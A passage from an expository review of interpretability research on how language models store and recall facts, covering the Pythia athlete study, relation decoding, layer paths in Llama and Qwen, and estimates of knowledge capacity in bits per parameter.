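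They then worked back from the output, removing as much of the model as they could while it still produced the right sport. One attention head in layer 16 reads the sport from the last token of the name. The researchers replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear classifier, which they built from the head's weights and the output vectors for the three sports. Accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 per cent.

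Accuracy also fell only slightly when the example and the question were dropped and Pythia processed just the athlete's name. The model thus looks up Jordan's sport whenever his name appears, as the enrichment account predicts. Attention was essential only in layers 0 and 1, where it copies the first name to the position of the surname. When the researchers replaced all later attention outputs with their averages, the classifier was right for 85 per cent of athletes after layer 6 and for up to 94 per cent after further layers.

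The remaining network was a stack of five MLP layers, numbered 2 to 6, with about 50,000 neurons in total. For athletes with a two-token name, its input is the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. A linear classifier can read the sport from its output. The network reached 86 per cent accuracy on a filtered set of names. The researchers had extracted it from a working language model rather than training it for the purpose, so explaining it would have meant explaining how a real model looks up a fact.

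### Michael Jordan, Tim Duncan and Michael Duncan

Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball. Suppose that a neuron in the first of these layers is to respond to basketball players. Its input weights give some score to each first name and each surname, and it becomes active when the sum exceeds a threshold θ. To respond to both players, it needs

Michael + Jordan > θ and Tim + Duncan > θ

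where each name stands for its score. Adding the two inequalities and regrouping gives

(Michael + Duncan) + (Tim + Jordan) > 2θ

At least one of the two sums in brackets must then exceed θ. The neuron will therefore also respond to a Michael Duncan or a Tim Jordan, whatever sport that person plays. No choice of scores avoids this, so the network has to identify the combination of names before it can look up the sport.

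Sanderson and Sun's toy neuron does this for one person. The five layers have 50,000 neurons, enough for one such neuron for each of the 1,500 athletes. But the same neurons also have to process every other name and phrase that Pythia has learned, so the researchers expected to find superposition.

A two-dimensional example shows how superposition works. Three features can be represented by unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. If only feature A is present, reading along its direction gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a neuron can clip to zero. Two dimensions can therefore hold three features without confusion if only one is present at a time. If A and B are both present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition suits names well because a token position rarely has to represent two athletes at once.

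Sharing neurons lets a model represent more athletes. Ten neurons can represent ten athletes if each athlete has their own neuron, but 120 if each athlete has a different group of three. Each neuron then responds to many unrelated people, so researchers can't tell from its activity alone which of them the text mentions.

### Two hypotheses about the neurons

The simplest hypothesis the team tested was single-step detokenisation, where detokenisation means combining several tokens into one concept. It assumes that each neuron independently detects certain pairs of first name and surname and adds everything the model has stored about those people. Each neuron does this for several athletes, with several neurons contributing to each one's facts. Since every neuron works directly from the name tokens, the five layers should not depend on one another's results.

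Google DeepMind's experiments contradicted this in three ways. When the researchers replaced the output that one MLP layer passed to another with an average, the model's predictions got markedly worse, especially if the output came from layer 2. This test alone is not decisive, because later layers might rely on layer 2 only to transform every name in the same fixed way.

They also took nine facts that Pythia had stored about Michael Jordan, including his college, his shirt number and his role in *Space Jam*, and measured how much each neuron mattered for each fact. If a neuron adds everything about Jordan at once, the neurons that matter for one fact should also matter for the others. But the correlations between facts were very low. The only moderate one was between the year of his NBA draft and the year he played at the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

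The third test measured how strongly a neuron responds to the combination of names over and above its response to each name separately. The researchers called this the non-linear excess:

excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name, Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) + E(neither name)

where E is the average value. A neuron that simply adds up the two names has an excess of zero. One that responds only to the full combination scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and one that responds equally to either name or both scores 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The researchers calculated the excess before and after each neuron's activation function, the step that suppresses negative values. For neurons that directly affected the sport, this step accounted for a median of only about 23 per cent of the excess. Earlier layers had already done most of the work of combining the names. The researchers warned against leaning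 too heavily on this result, since the experiment involved many subjective choices.

The other hypothesis, hash and lookup, allows several stages. A hash function turns similar inputs into outputs that look unrelated. The first few layers would hash names in this way, giving Michael Jordan and Michael Duncan almost perpendicular vectors. The input weights of a neuron in a later layer could then be the sum of many basketball players' hashed vectors. The neuron would respond to Jordan and Tim Duncan but not to Michael Duncan, because the sums that caused the earlier problem don't hold for hashed vectors.

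The results contradict the strict form of this hypothesis, which implies that the hashing layers contain no information about sport and treat famous and unknown names alike. A probe for the sport improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, though with a noticeable jump between layers 4 and 5, and known names produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones.

However, the layers did partly break the additive structure. If a layer treated first and last names separately, its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would add up to the same vector as its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Most of the MLP layers were 60 to 70 per cent of the way from this equality to having no additive structure.

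One neuron in layer 5 resembled the lookup part of the hypothesis. It was more active for a random baseball player than for a random other athlete about 89 per cent of the time. Fixing it at its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But part of its effect was to amplify a baseball signal from earlier layers. On ordinary text, it also responded to cricket and to the word "External" in the heading "External Links".

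The team thought a looser version of hash and lookup might be partly right, in which the early layers already contain some information about the sport. They found hardly any way to test this version, because almost any result would fit it. They could show which layers looked up the sport, but they considered themselves to have failed at their main goal, which was to explain how the neurons did it.

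### Why there may be nothing more to find

In a companion article, Google DeepMind's researchers argued that the failure was to be expected. An image classifier might detect edges as an intermediate step, because edges help it recognise pictures it has never seen. Recalling memorised facts involves no such steps, since knowing LeBron James's team does not help anyone work out Donovan Mitchell's. Listing a neuron's value for every athlete, such as 3 for James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge, would describe the neuron exactly without explaining it.

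The argument is convincing for pure memorisation, but the athlete task is not purely memorisation. A probe can predict the sport from the last token of a name better than chance, and the researchers suspected that Pythia also uses clues such as a name's cultural origin. Facts about the same person are often correlated too, and the model can learn these correlations during training. The neurons could therefore have interpretable structure that these experiments missed.

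The researchers still found it useful to think of the five layers as producing a "multi-token embedding". The early MLP layers seem to act like the table that gives each token its initial vector, but for names of several tokens. They turn "Michael Jordan" into a vector from which later layers can extract his sport, team or country. This doesn't require a simple rule, just as nobody expects to find reasoning steps in the token table.

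### Reading an attribute with one matrix

If the attributes are all in one vector, the later layers only have to pick one out. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a single matrix per relation can do this. For a given relation, such as "plays the instrument", let F(s) be the final vector that the model computes from the subject vector s. Near a particular subject s₀, calculus gives the linear approximation

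F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, where b = F(s₀) − Ws₀

The matrix W contains the derivatives of F at s₀, so it describes how small changes in the subject vector change the output. The researchers averaged W and b over eight subjects, then multiplied W by a constant greater than one because the approximation underestimated how much the output changes. If the relation is linear, a matrix estimated from eight musicians such as Miles Davis should also give the right instrument for other musicians.

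They tried 47 relations in GPT-J, using only facts that the model got right. For 48 per cent of the relations, the linear formula predicted the same first token as the full model for most subjects. It was much less accurate when they applied it to the name's initial vector, so it depends on the enrichment in the early layers. One can also use the inverse of W to calculate how to change Miles Davis's vector so that the model outputs that he plays the guitar.

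For other relations, the formula failed even though GPT-J gave the right answers. None of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched the model's answers for more than 6 per cent of company chief executives. The model must retrieve these facts in some way that a single matrix can't capture. Some attributes are therefore harder to read from an enriched vector than others, and the three sports in the athlete study may be unusually easy.

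Even the successful matrices pick out broad properties rather than separate relations. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) found this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying the matrix for each relation to the subjects of all the others. For example, the matrices for the country of a capital city and the country of a dish both extract "country of" in general. Because of this overlap, a much smaller set of numbers can replace the whole collection of matrices with little loss of accuracy, but the matrices work for a new relation only if it is close in meaning to one already in the collection.

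### How "basketball" adds up

*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) examines how Pythia 2.8B selects the right attribute, using 106 prompts that cover ten relations. The model computes a score u_w · h, called a logit, for each word w from its final vector h. Since h is a sum, each component c contributes u_w · c to the logit, ignoring a rescaling step. An attention head's contribution can be split further by the token from which the head took the information.

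Several kinds of component contribute to the model's answer. Subject heads read from the name and raise the scores of the subject's attributes, often including ones irrelevant to the prompt. In "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one subject head still raises the score of "basketball" considerably. Relation heads read from the words of the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers, such as many different countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. The MLP layers at the last token behave much like relation heads.

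For example, given "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", Pythia ranks France first, followed by Belgium and Paris. Belgium fits the relation because it is a country, and Paris fits the subject because the tower is there. France ranks first because it receives support from both the subject and the relation.

On the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one mixed head in layer 22 adds 0.397 to the logit of "basketball" from the name and 1.026 from the relation. Other tokens add a little more, for a total of 1.427. The relation adds more to "games" (1.082), but the name adds less, so "games" totals 1.354. The difference of 0.073 multiplies the odds of "basketball" over "games" by only e^0.073, or about 1.08, so the model's confidence in "basketball" has to come from many components together.

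Over the whole dataset, subject heads contributed 18 per cent of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24 per cent, mixed heads 27 per cent and MLP layers 30 per cent. These shares leave out several components that lowered the logit. When the researchers cut off any one of these four groups from the output, the model's loss rose for every relation they reported, by between 11 and 714 per cent.

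This revises the last step of Geva and colleagues' three-step account, in which the last token uses the relation to query the subject's vector, so that attention heads extract only the attribute that fits. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads where the relation affected what was extracted from the subject, all of them for facts about countries. In most cases, the subject and the relation each made a range of words more likely, and the right answer was the word in both ranges. The knockout results fit both accounts, because blocking the relation also removes whatever the relation heads would have added.

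Most of the work on the additive account concerns one model and common, mostly single-token answers such as sports and countries. In the larger Pythia 6.9B, however, relation heads often favoured the right answer, because other heads had already copied information about the athlete to the word "sport". When the researchers blocked this copying, the head they examined went back to favouring much the same sports for every athlete.

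Chughtai and colleagues also suggest that these results may explain why models often fail to reverse a fact. Enriching the vector for A and having a head extract B works only in the direction from A to B. Training on "A is B" strengthens that route but not one from B to A.

### Features in place of neurons

Since 2023, researchers have developed tools that avoid some of the problems of studying single neurons. A sparse autoencoder shows which features a vector contains, but not how an MLP layer computes them. A transcoder comes closer to showing this computation. It turns the layer's input into a small number of active features and uses them to predict the layer's output, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains. A cross-layer transcoder also predicts what these features contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers.

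*Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder and drew graphs of how the transcoder's features influence one another and the answer. One prompt it examined was "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Such a graph can show that features for the athlete lead to features for basketball, which is easier to follow than the activity of 50,000 neurons. But researchers train a transcoder only to match the output of the MLP layers, and it may compute that output differently. The athlete study's unanswered question, how Pythia's own neurons turn a name into a sport, therefore remains open.

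The features may also be more like neurons than they look. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If that holds for the layers that look up names, more neurons there may have recognisable roles like the baseball neuron's than the athlete study led its authors to expect.

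## Several sets of layers that yield the same fact in Llama and Qwen

The athlete study reduced Pythia's lookup to five consecutive MLP layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers a model needs to recall a single fact and whether more than one set of layers is enough to recall it. They studied two newer open models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers).

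### Locking and isolating Angela Merkel

Given "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the model should answer "German". The last token, "is", can read from the vectors of her name at any layer. To find the layer after which the name needs no more processing, the researchers copied its vectors from the output of a given layer into all higher layers and processed the other tokens as usual. They call this operation lock. The lowest layer at which they can lock the name and still get "German" is the latest point at which the path can end.

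Some layers below that point may be unnecessary. To find them, the researchers also ran a prompt with a different answer, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". The second subject must be of the same type as the first and have as many tokens. In an operation they call isolate, Merkel's vectors pass only through chosen layers, while the layers in between receive the vectors from the Gates run. If the chosen layers are 4 and 8, the inputs at the name are

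x₄ = e(Merkel), x₈ = L₄(x₄), x_ℓ = x_ℓ(Gates) for every other layer ℓ below 8

where e(Merkel) is the name's initial vector and L₄(x₄) is the output of layer 4. The Gates vectors stop "is" from picking up anything about Merkel from the skipped layers. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need them.

A model with 32 layers has more than four billion subsets of layers, so the researchers used a greedy search, which makes the longest jump it can at each step. In their example, a jump from the initial vector to layer 5 makes the model answer "English" instead of "German", but a jump to layer 4 works. The search then jumps from layer 4 to layer 8 and continues until locking the latest output gives "German". The researchers call the result a minimal path because each of its layers is necessary. It may not be the shortest path, because a long early jump may force shorter ones later.

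### Most facts have a second path

For each model, Hochman and colleagues selected 2,000 CounterFact prompts with single-token answers that the model got right. On average, the name needed no more processing after layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen, though a few facts took until layer 15 or 20. The paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the initial vector as one step, so a single layer was rarely enough. In Llama, 33.1 per cent of paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 78.6 per cent in Qwen.

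The word "non-contiguous" in the paper's title describes Qwen's paths better than Llama's. Two-thirds of Llama's paths skip no layers, and a typical one is the model's first few layers in order. The average path skips 0.7 layers in Llama and 2.0 in Qwen.

To look for alternatives, the researchers continued the search past the layer they had found with lock. This turned up a different path for 80.1 per cent of facts in Llama and 82.7 per cent in Qwen. On average, these paths had 9.5 steps in Llama and 10.5 in Qwen, and they ended much later, at layers 13.9 and 18.1. Two paths count as different even if they share most of their layers. However, joining the start of one path to the end of the other produced further working paths for 35.4 per cent of Llama's prompts and 32.8 per cent of Qwen's.

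The depth of the alternative paths depends partly on the method, since a search for the longest jumps will reach deep layers unless it is constrained. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with Merkel's own latest vector instead of Gates's, the alternative paths ended even later, at layers 17.7 and 20.9. The number of steps hardly changed, so it is probably more reliable than the depth.

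### When the final vector is not enough

If a path ends with a vector that contains the answer, the later layers should be able to produce the answer from that vector alone. Hochman and colleagues tested this in four ways. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model failed to give the right answer in these tests.

| Test | Llama, main path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, main path | Qwen, alternative |
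|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates's vectors in all layers after the path | 99.5 | 94.95 | 99.4 | 94.35 |
| Final vector in all later layers, Gates's in earlier ones | 44.5 | 76.6 | 56.05 | 76.85 |
| Final vector in path layers and all later layers, Gates's elsewhere | 34.45 | 48.25 | 53.2 | 64.55 |
| Final vector in every layer | 37.0 | 61.95 | 62.65 | 78.65 |

The model almost always needs the final vector, but that vector alone fails about half the time on the main paths. Gates's vectors in the early layers might cause these failures, since "is" reads from those layers too. The last test still fails often without anything from the Gates run, but it gives the lowest layers a vector that normally exists only higher up, which could cause failures of its own.

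In a further experiment, which is easier to interpret, the researchers gave a path layer Gates's vector as input but restored Merkel's vector as its output. This let the path continue but stopped later tokens from reading about Merkel at that layer. In 50.1 per cent of Llama's main paths and 63.8 per cent of Qwen's, at least one layer had to pass information about Merkel directly to later tokens. For these facts, entity enrichment doesn't end with one complete vector from which the model reads the answer. About 15 per cent of all paths needed this transfer as early as layer 0, where the researchers didn't expect the model to have computed the attribute yet. The later tokens may be picking up Merkel's identity there rather than her language.

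### Does a path show where the fact is stored?

Hochman and colleagues conclude that knowledge is spread over several layers, and they call the usual view that specific MLP layers store facts "simplistic and misleading". They think this could explain the mismatch between tracing and editing, because an edit may succeed at any step the computation depends on, whether or not the fact is stored there.

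However, a layer can be necessary without storing any part of the fact. The researchers say that a necessary layer may extract the attribute from the weights, prepare the vector for that extraction, or put the result into a form that later layers can read. Of five necessary layers, four could do preparatory work and only one store "German". The alternative paths are better evidence for distributed storage, but only if they avoid every layer that stores the fact on the main path, and two different paths could still share such a layer.

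Lock also affects only the tokens of the name. After layer 4.6, the remaining layers still run in full at "is", the position where Chughtai and colleagues found MLP layers contributing to Pythia's answers. Llama might therefore need its early layers only to identify Merkel, and look up her language later, at "is". A test by Hochman and colleagues counts somewhat against this. They inserted the name's vectors into another prompt to see whether the model could spell out the full name, and it could do so at some point along only 12.9 per cent of Llama's main paths and 9.1 per cent of Qwen's. But a vector may identify Merkel well enough for later layers even if the model can't spell out her full name from it.

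It is also unclear whether the model ever uses the alternative paths in an undisturbed run. Hochman and colleagues say the paths may be remnants of training. Transformers generally tolerate missing layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted or swapped neighbouring layers and found that the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their prediction accuracy. This does not mean the layers are interchangeable. In *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024), giving all the middle layers the central layer's weights did more damage than skipping them.

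In an ordinary run, layer 8 never receives the output of layer 4 directly. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions often produce vectors unlike any the model normally computes, and that such vectors can activate hidden pathways. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that patching along a single direction can activate a normally dormant part of the network. Hochman and colleagues avoid that specific problem by swapping whole vectors, but their unusual sequences of layers may also activate pathways the model doesn't normally use. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), other researchers have replied that such effects can still be meaningful. That seems right for redundancy, since even a dormant route that yields "German" is part of what the weights contain.

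In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled single attention layers during factual recall and found that another layer compensated. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) reports separate sets of neurons for the same fact, at least one of which has to be active for the model to recall it. On this evidence, redundancy is well established in damaged models, but its role in ordinary recall remains unknown.

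### Early attention in Qwen

Hochman and colleagues treat each layer as a unit, so their paths don't show whether a layer contributed through its attention heads or its MLP. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* compares the two in 17 models, with 100 prompts for each. In causal tracing at the last subject token, the largest effect came from restoring early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, but from restoring early attention layers in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

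Meng and colleagues' freezing test gave the opposite result when applied to the layers where each component had shown the most concentrated effect. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, blocking the MLP removed 83.55 per cent of the restoration effect, while blocking attention removed only 8.25 per cent. The paper attributes this to information getting around a blocked attention layer. It relies instead on an experiment that set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 words were related to the subject. Removing early attention substantially lowered this count in both Qwen and Llama 3.2 3B, so the difference doesn't follow model families exactly.

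Early attention can be essential without storing facts. In Pythia, for example, it brings a first name to the position of the surname. Qwen's attention effect remained when the restoration test was repeated with single-token subjects, so joining names can't be the whole explanation, though attention at a one-token name can still bring in the words before it. The number of heads, MLP size, type of attention and vocabulary size didn't explain the difference either.

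Other studies find a smaller difference. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They found the main early effect in the MLP layers of both models, and a secondary attention effect only in Qwen. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) also finds a strong attention effect in roughly layers 1 to 5 of Qwen2.5 7B, in addition to the MLP effect. Qwen's attention effect seems to survive further training. Park and Jo also found it in Dream, a model that starts from Qwen's weights but learns to fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. DeepSeek's models built on Qwen mostly show it too, but the one built on Llama does not.

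The layers most involved in recall may also vary more by topic in Qwen. *ACE* (2025) reports that they shift across subject areas in Qwen3 8B but stay the same in GPT-J.

### MLP vectors become more specialised

If facts are spread over many layers, each layer might still devote particular weights to particular topics. Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, measured this in 20 open models with up to 14 billion weights. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions on each of 525 Wikipedia topics and looked for neurons whose activity differed most between questions about a topic and unrelated ones. They then switched off between 10 and 50 per cent of the MLP neurons in every layer except the first five, starting with those that differed most, and calculated

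specialisation = |G_after − T_after| / G_before

where G is the accuracy on unrelated questions and T the accuracy on questions about the topic. A high score means that the model lost the topic but kept the rest.

Models with more knowledge had higher scores, with a correlation of 0.92. Within the Qwen1.5 family, the score rose from 0.019 with 0.5 billion weights to 0.184 with 14 billion. In OLMo 2, a 7-billion-weight model with published checkpoints, specialisation appeared only late in training.

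Part of this correlation follows from the formula. Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent accuracy. If a model starts at 30 per cent and falls to chance on one topic only, its score is (0.30 − 0.25)/0.30, or 0.17. A model that starts at 82 per cent can reach 0.70. Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern with open-ended questions, where guessing helps much less, so the trend is probably real but weaker than 0.92 suggests.

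They also trained Llama 2 7B further on ten topics. Its accuracy rose from 60 to 67 per cent when they trained only the neurons most active for those topics, but fell to 58 when they trained the same number of neurons chosen at random. Training all MLP neurons raised it to 63. With only ten topics and a reported spread of up to 30 points, these results are weak support for their claim that specialisation itself improves performance.

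These neurons are also specialised only in a relative sense, since the gap between a topic and the rest was widest with about 20 per cent of neurons switched off. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, so 20 per cent in 27 layers is about 77,000 neurons. This is compatible with distributed storage, since a topic can have its own group of neurons in each of many layers.

The results are harder to reconcile on timing. Llama's average path at the name ends at layer 4.6, but Hong and colleagues removed knowledge of particular topics while leaving the first five layers intact. Later layers must therefore contain topic-specific material. They may look up facts at later tokens or only help to produce the answer, so recall is not necessarily finished when the path at the name ends.

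Specialisation in the MLP layers also doesn't contradict the findings on Qwen's attention, because Hong and colleagues never disabled attention or intervened in the early layers, where its effect is strongest. They acknowledge that attention may hold knowledge too. The claim that Qwen stores its facts mainly in attention is harder to accept, because blocking the MLP outputs removed much of the restoration effect. More likely, Qwen depends heavily on early attention to gather the information its MLP layers need to look up a fact.

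## How many facts fit in the weights: synthetic biographies and constructed layers

Patching a trained model such as Llama or Qwen can locate the layers it needs to recall a fact, but it doesn't help much in measuring how many facts the model can hold. That requires knowing which facts the model has seen and how often, and nobody knows this for a model trained on the web. Test scores are a poor substitute. Llama 70B has ten times as many weights as Llama 7B and scores 1.3 times as high on one test of world knowledge (63.6 per cent against 48.9), but that doesn't mean it holds only 1.3 times as many facts.

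Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used this comparison as a warning and trained their own models on invented people instead. They knew every fact about these people and could count how often each one appeared in training. The models couldn't have learned the facts elsewhere or inferred them from other facts, because a program made up the people and drew their details at random.

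### A person in 47.6 bits

Each invented person has a name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on 2 October 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. The program writes each biography as six sentences in random order, choosing from 50 templates for each sentence.

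A choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits of information. A birth date, one of 67,200 possible dates, carries about 16 bits, and an employer, one of 263, carries about 8. The city of work adds nothing because it follows from the employer. The other attributes and a pronoun bring the total to 47.6 bits per person. The model also has to learn which of the 160 million possible names appear in the data. If the data contain a million people, each name adds log₂(160 million / 1 million), or about 7.3 bits.

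Models rarely learn everything perfectly, so Allen-Zhu and Li also counted partial knowledge:

stored bits = N (log₂ N₀ − loss_name) + N (log₂ S₀ − loss_value)

Here N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names and S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes. The two losses are the averages of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives to a correct name or to all of a person's correct attributes. A model that gives the right employer a probability of one half instead of 1/263 has stored about 7 of the 8 bits. Predicting the words "was born on" doesn't add to the count of stored bits, because they contain no fact about the person.

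### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li divided the number of bits each model stored by its number of weights, or parameters. They trained versions of GPT-2 with 1 million to 500 million parameters on synthetic biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the peak ratio was slightly above 2 bits per parameter regardless of the model's depth or width, and no model exceeded 2.3. Models whose data required at most 1.8 bits per parameter learned nearly all of it. With 100 exposures, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter, so storing a fact seen 100 times takes about twice as many parameters as storing one seen 1,000 times.

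Other designs came surprisingly close to these figures:

| Design | After 1,000 exposures | After 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | about 2 bits | about 1 bit |
| Llama or Mistral | about the same as GPT-2 | up to 1.3 times lower |
| GPT-2 without MLP layers | about the same | more than 1.5 times lower |
| GPT-2 with 32 experts per layer | 1.3 times lower | 1.5 times lower |

The mixture-of-experts model uses only 8.8 per cent of its weights for any one token, yet it can store facts in nearly all of them. Models without MLP layers can also store facts, which shows that attention layers can hold them, but not that they do so in a model with both kinds of layer.

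Quantisation means rounding the weights so that each takes less memory. Going from 16 to 8 bits per weight after training had a negligible effect on how many facts the model stored, but going to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. A 4-bit weight could in principle hold 2 bits of knowledge, so the rounding method may have caused the loss. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest quantising during training instead.

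They also report that removing the last layer of a nearly full model could destroy far more than that layer's share of the knowledge, though they omit the details of this experiment. This seems to conflict with the spare paths that Hochman and colleagues found in Llama and Qwen. Both results could hold if Llama and Qwen are less full, because a model close to its limit has no room for spare copies. The alternative paths in Llama and Qwen may also share the weights that hold the fact.

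The figure of 2 bits also assumes that the training text contains little besides the biographies to be learned. In another experiment, seven-eighths of the text was filler about 100 million other people, each of whom appeared far less than once on average. After 100 exposures to each useful biography, the models had stored 20 times less about those people than they did without the filler. Even after 1,000 exposures, they had stored 1.3 times less than models given 100 exposures without filler. Filler that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people did no harm. Adding a special token at the start of each useful biography reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one, apparently because it helped the model distinguish useful text from filler. Web text contains plenty of both kinds of filler, so models trained on it probably store rare facts much less efficiently than the 2-bit figure suggests.

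Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than the English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain. The capacity figure follows from their experiments, but the comparison is a guess. They count about 20.5 billion words in these texts, so the comparison assumes less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising all of Wikidata in 100 passes would take a far larger model, with about a trillion weights.

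### Random strings and the figure of 3.6

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at about 3.6 bits per parameter with data that contained no facts at all. They trained small GPT-2-style models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. One token carries 11 bits and one string 704. If a model has memorised part of a string, it predicts the string better than chance, and a compression program could use those predictions to write it in fewer bits. The saving is the amount memorised:

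memorised bits = 704 − Σ_t log₂(1/p_t)

where p_t is the probability that the model gives to the t-th token. As the researchers added more strings, the total for each model rose and then levelled off, and they took the maximum as its capacity. It averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights. Doubling the memory for each weight therefore added only 9 per cent.

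Morris and colleagues call their result slightly larger than Allen-Zhu and Li's, but the two figures measure different things. Every token counts towards the total for random strings, while only the facts count for biographies, even though the model also uses some of its weights to process English sentences. It must also produce Forger's birthday after any of 50 templates and with the facts in any order, whereas a random string has only one continuation. The amount of training differs too. A Morris model with 6.86 million weights held about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings, and with a data set of that size it would have trained on each string more than 50,000 times. So 3.6 bits per weight is closer to a limit on raw storage, and 2 bits per weight better indicates how many facts a model can look up by name.

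Neither number is universal. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a test modelled on that of Morris and colleagues to random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. This variation matters when such figures are used to estimate a model's size from the facts it knows. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which aims to estimate the size of models whose makers keep it secret, uses a theoretical range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter to link facts to size.

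Memorisation is harder to measure in ordinary text, because a model can predict much of it without having memorised it. Morris and colleagues therefore counted only the information a model stored about a passage beyond what a reference model could predict. As the researchers added training text, the models memorised passages until they reached capacity, then began to rely more on patterns that also helped predict new text.

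### A million facts in five million weights

Suppose a model has to learn one million facts, each with one of 1,000 equally likely values. Each fact carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so together they carry about 10 million bits. At 2 bits per weight, storing them takes about 5 million weights. If the model sees each fact only 100 times, it stores about 1 bit per weight and needs about 10 million weights.

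The calculation assumes that the model has already stored the million subjects and that their attributes follow no pattern. Real attributes are less evenly spread. If half the subjects shared one attribute and the rest were spread evenly over the other 999, each fact would carry only about 6 bits, and 3 million weights would be enough. A model can also use fewer weights when one fact follows from another, as when a person's employer determines the city they work in.

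### Interference in a sum of outer products

These figures describe how much a model can store but not how. The linear associative memory behind ROME offers a simple model of how. It adds up one outer product of a value and a key for each of N facts:

W = Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ

If keys and values have d entries, W has d² weights. For keys of length one, looking up fact j gives

W k_j = v_j + Σ_{i≠j} (k_i · k_j) v_i

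The first term is the right value and the rest is interference from other facts. If the keys for France and Belgium have an overlap of 0.1, asking for the capital of France returns Paris plus a tenth of Brussels. Paris is still the largest part of the result, but there may be thousands of other countries, towns and people, and the interference from them adds up.

Perpendicular keys would avoid this interference, but there can be only d of them, so a matrix with d² weights would hold only d facts. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove that random keys, which are nearly perpendicular, allow far more facts.

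Their result is easiest to understand from the scores. The model compares the output with every possible value and picks the best match. The right value scores about 1. A wrong value v_l scores

v_l · W k_j = Σ_i (v_l · v_i)(k_i · k_j)

The dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 1/√d in size, and as likely to be negative as positive. Most of the N terms in the sum are therefore about 1/d in size, and their random signs make them largely cancel, so they add up to only about √N/d. The right answer scores highest as long as N is well below d². With a thousand dimensions and 10,000 facts, ten times as many as there are perpendicular directions, the typical interference is 0.1, while the right answer scores 1. With a million facts, the interference is also about 1, and recall breaks down. The exact limit is lower than d² by a logarithmic factor, because the right answer must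 outscore every wrong answer, not just a typical one.

This calculation assumes that each key has its own value. If many subjects share an answer, as when many athletes play the same sport, their errors all add to the score of the same wrong answer instead of spreading across different answers. The capacity of a linear memory may then drop back to about d.

A nonlinearity helps because it can shrink small overlaps much more than large ones. Nichani and colleagues construct a wide MLP layer that computes approximately

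MLP(x) ≈ Σ_i (k_i · x)^q v_i

for a power q that depends on the width. An overlap of 1 remains 1, while 0.1 becomes 0.01 when squared and 0.001 when cubed. The layer can then hold a number of facts roughly proportional to its m × d weights per matrix, where m is the number of neurons. A linear memory already stores facts in proportion to its weights, but it has only d² of them. The nonlinearity lets the layer put more weights to use without longer vectors.

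No method can do much better than this, because storing N facts that each have one of M equally likely values takes at least N log₂ M bits, the same calculation as in the example of a million facts. In small one-layer transformers that Nichani and colleagues trained, the number of stored facts also grew in proportion to the total number of weights. The models could make up for fewer MLP weights with more attention weights, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's result for models without MLP layers.

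### Layers built to hold chosen facts

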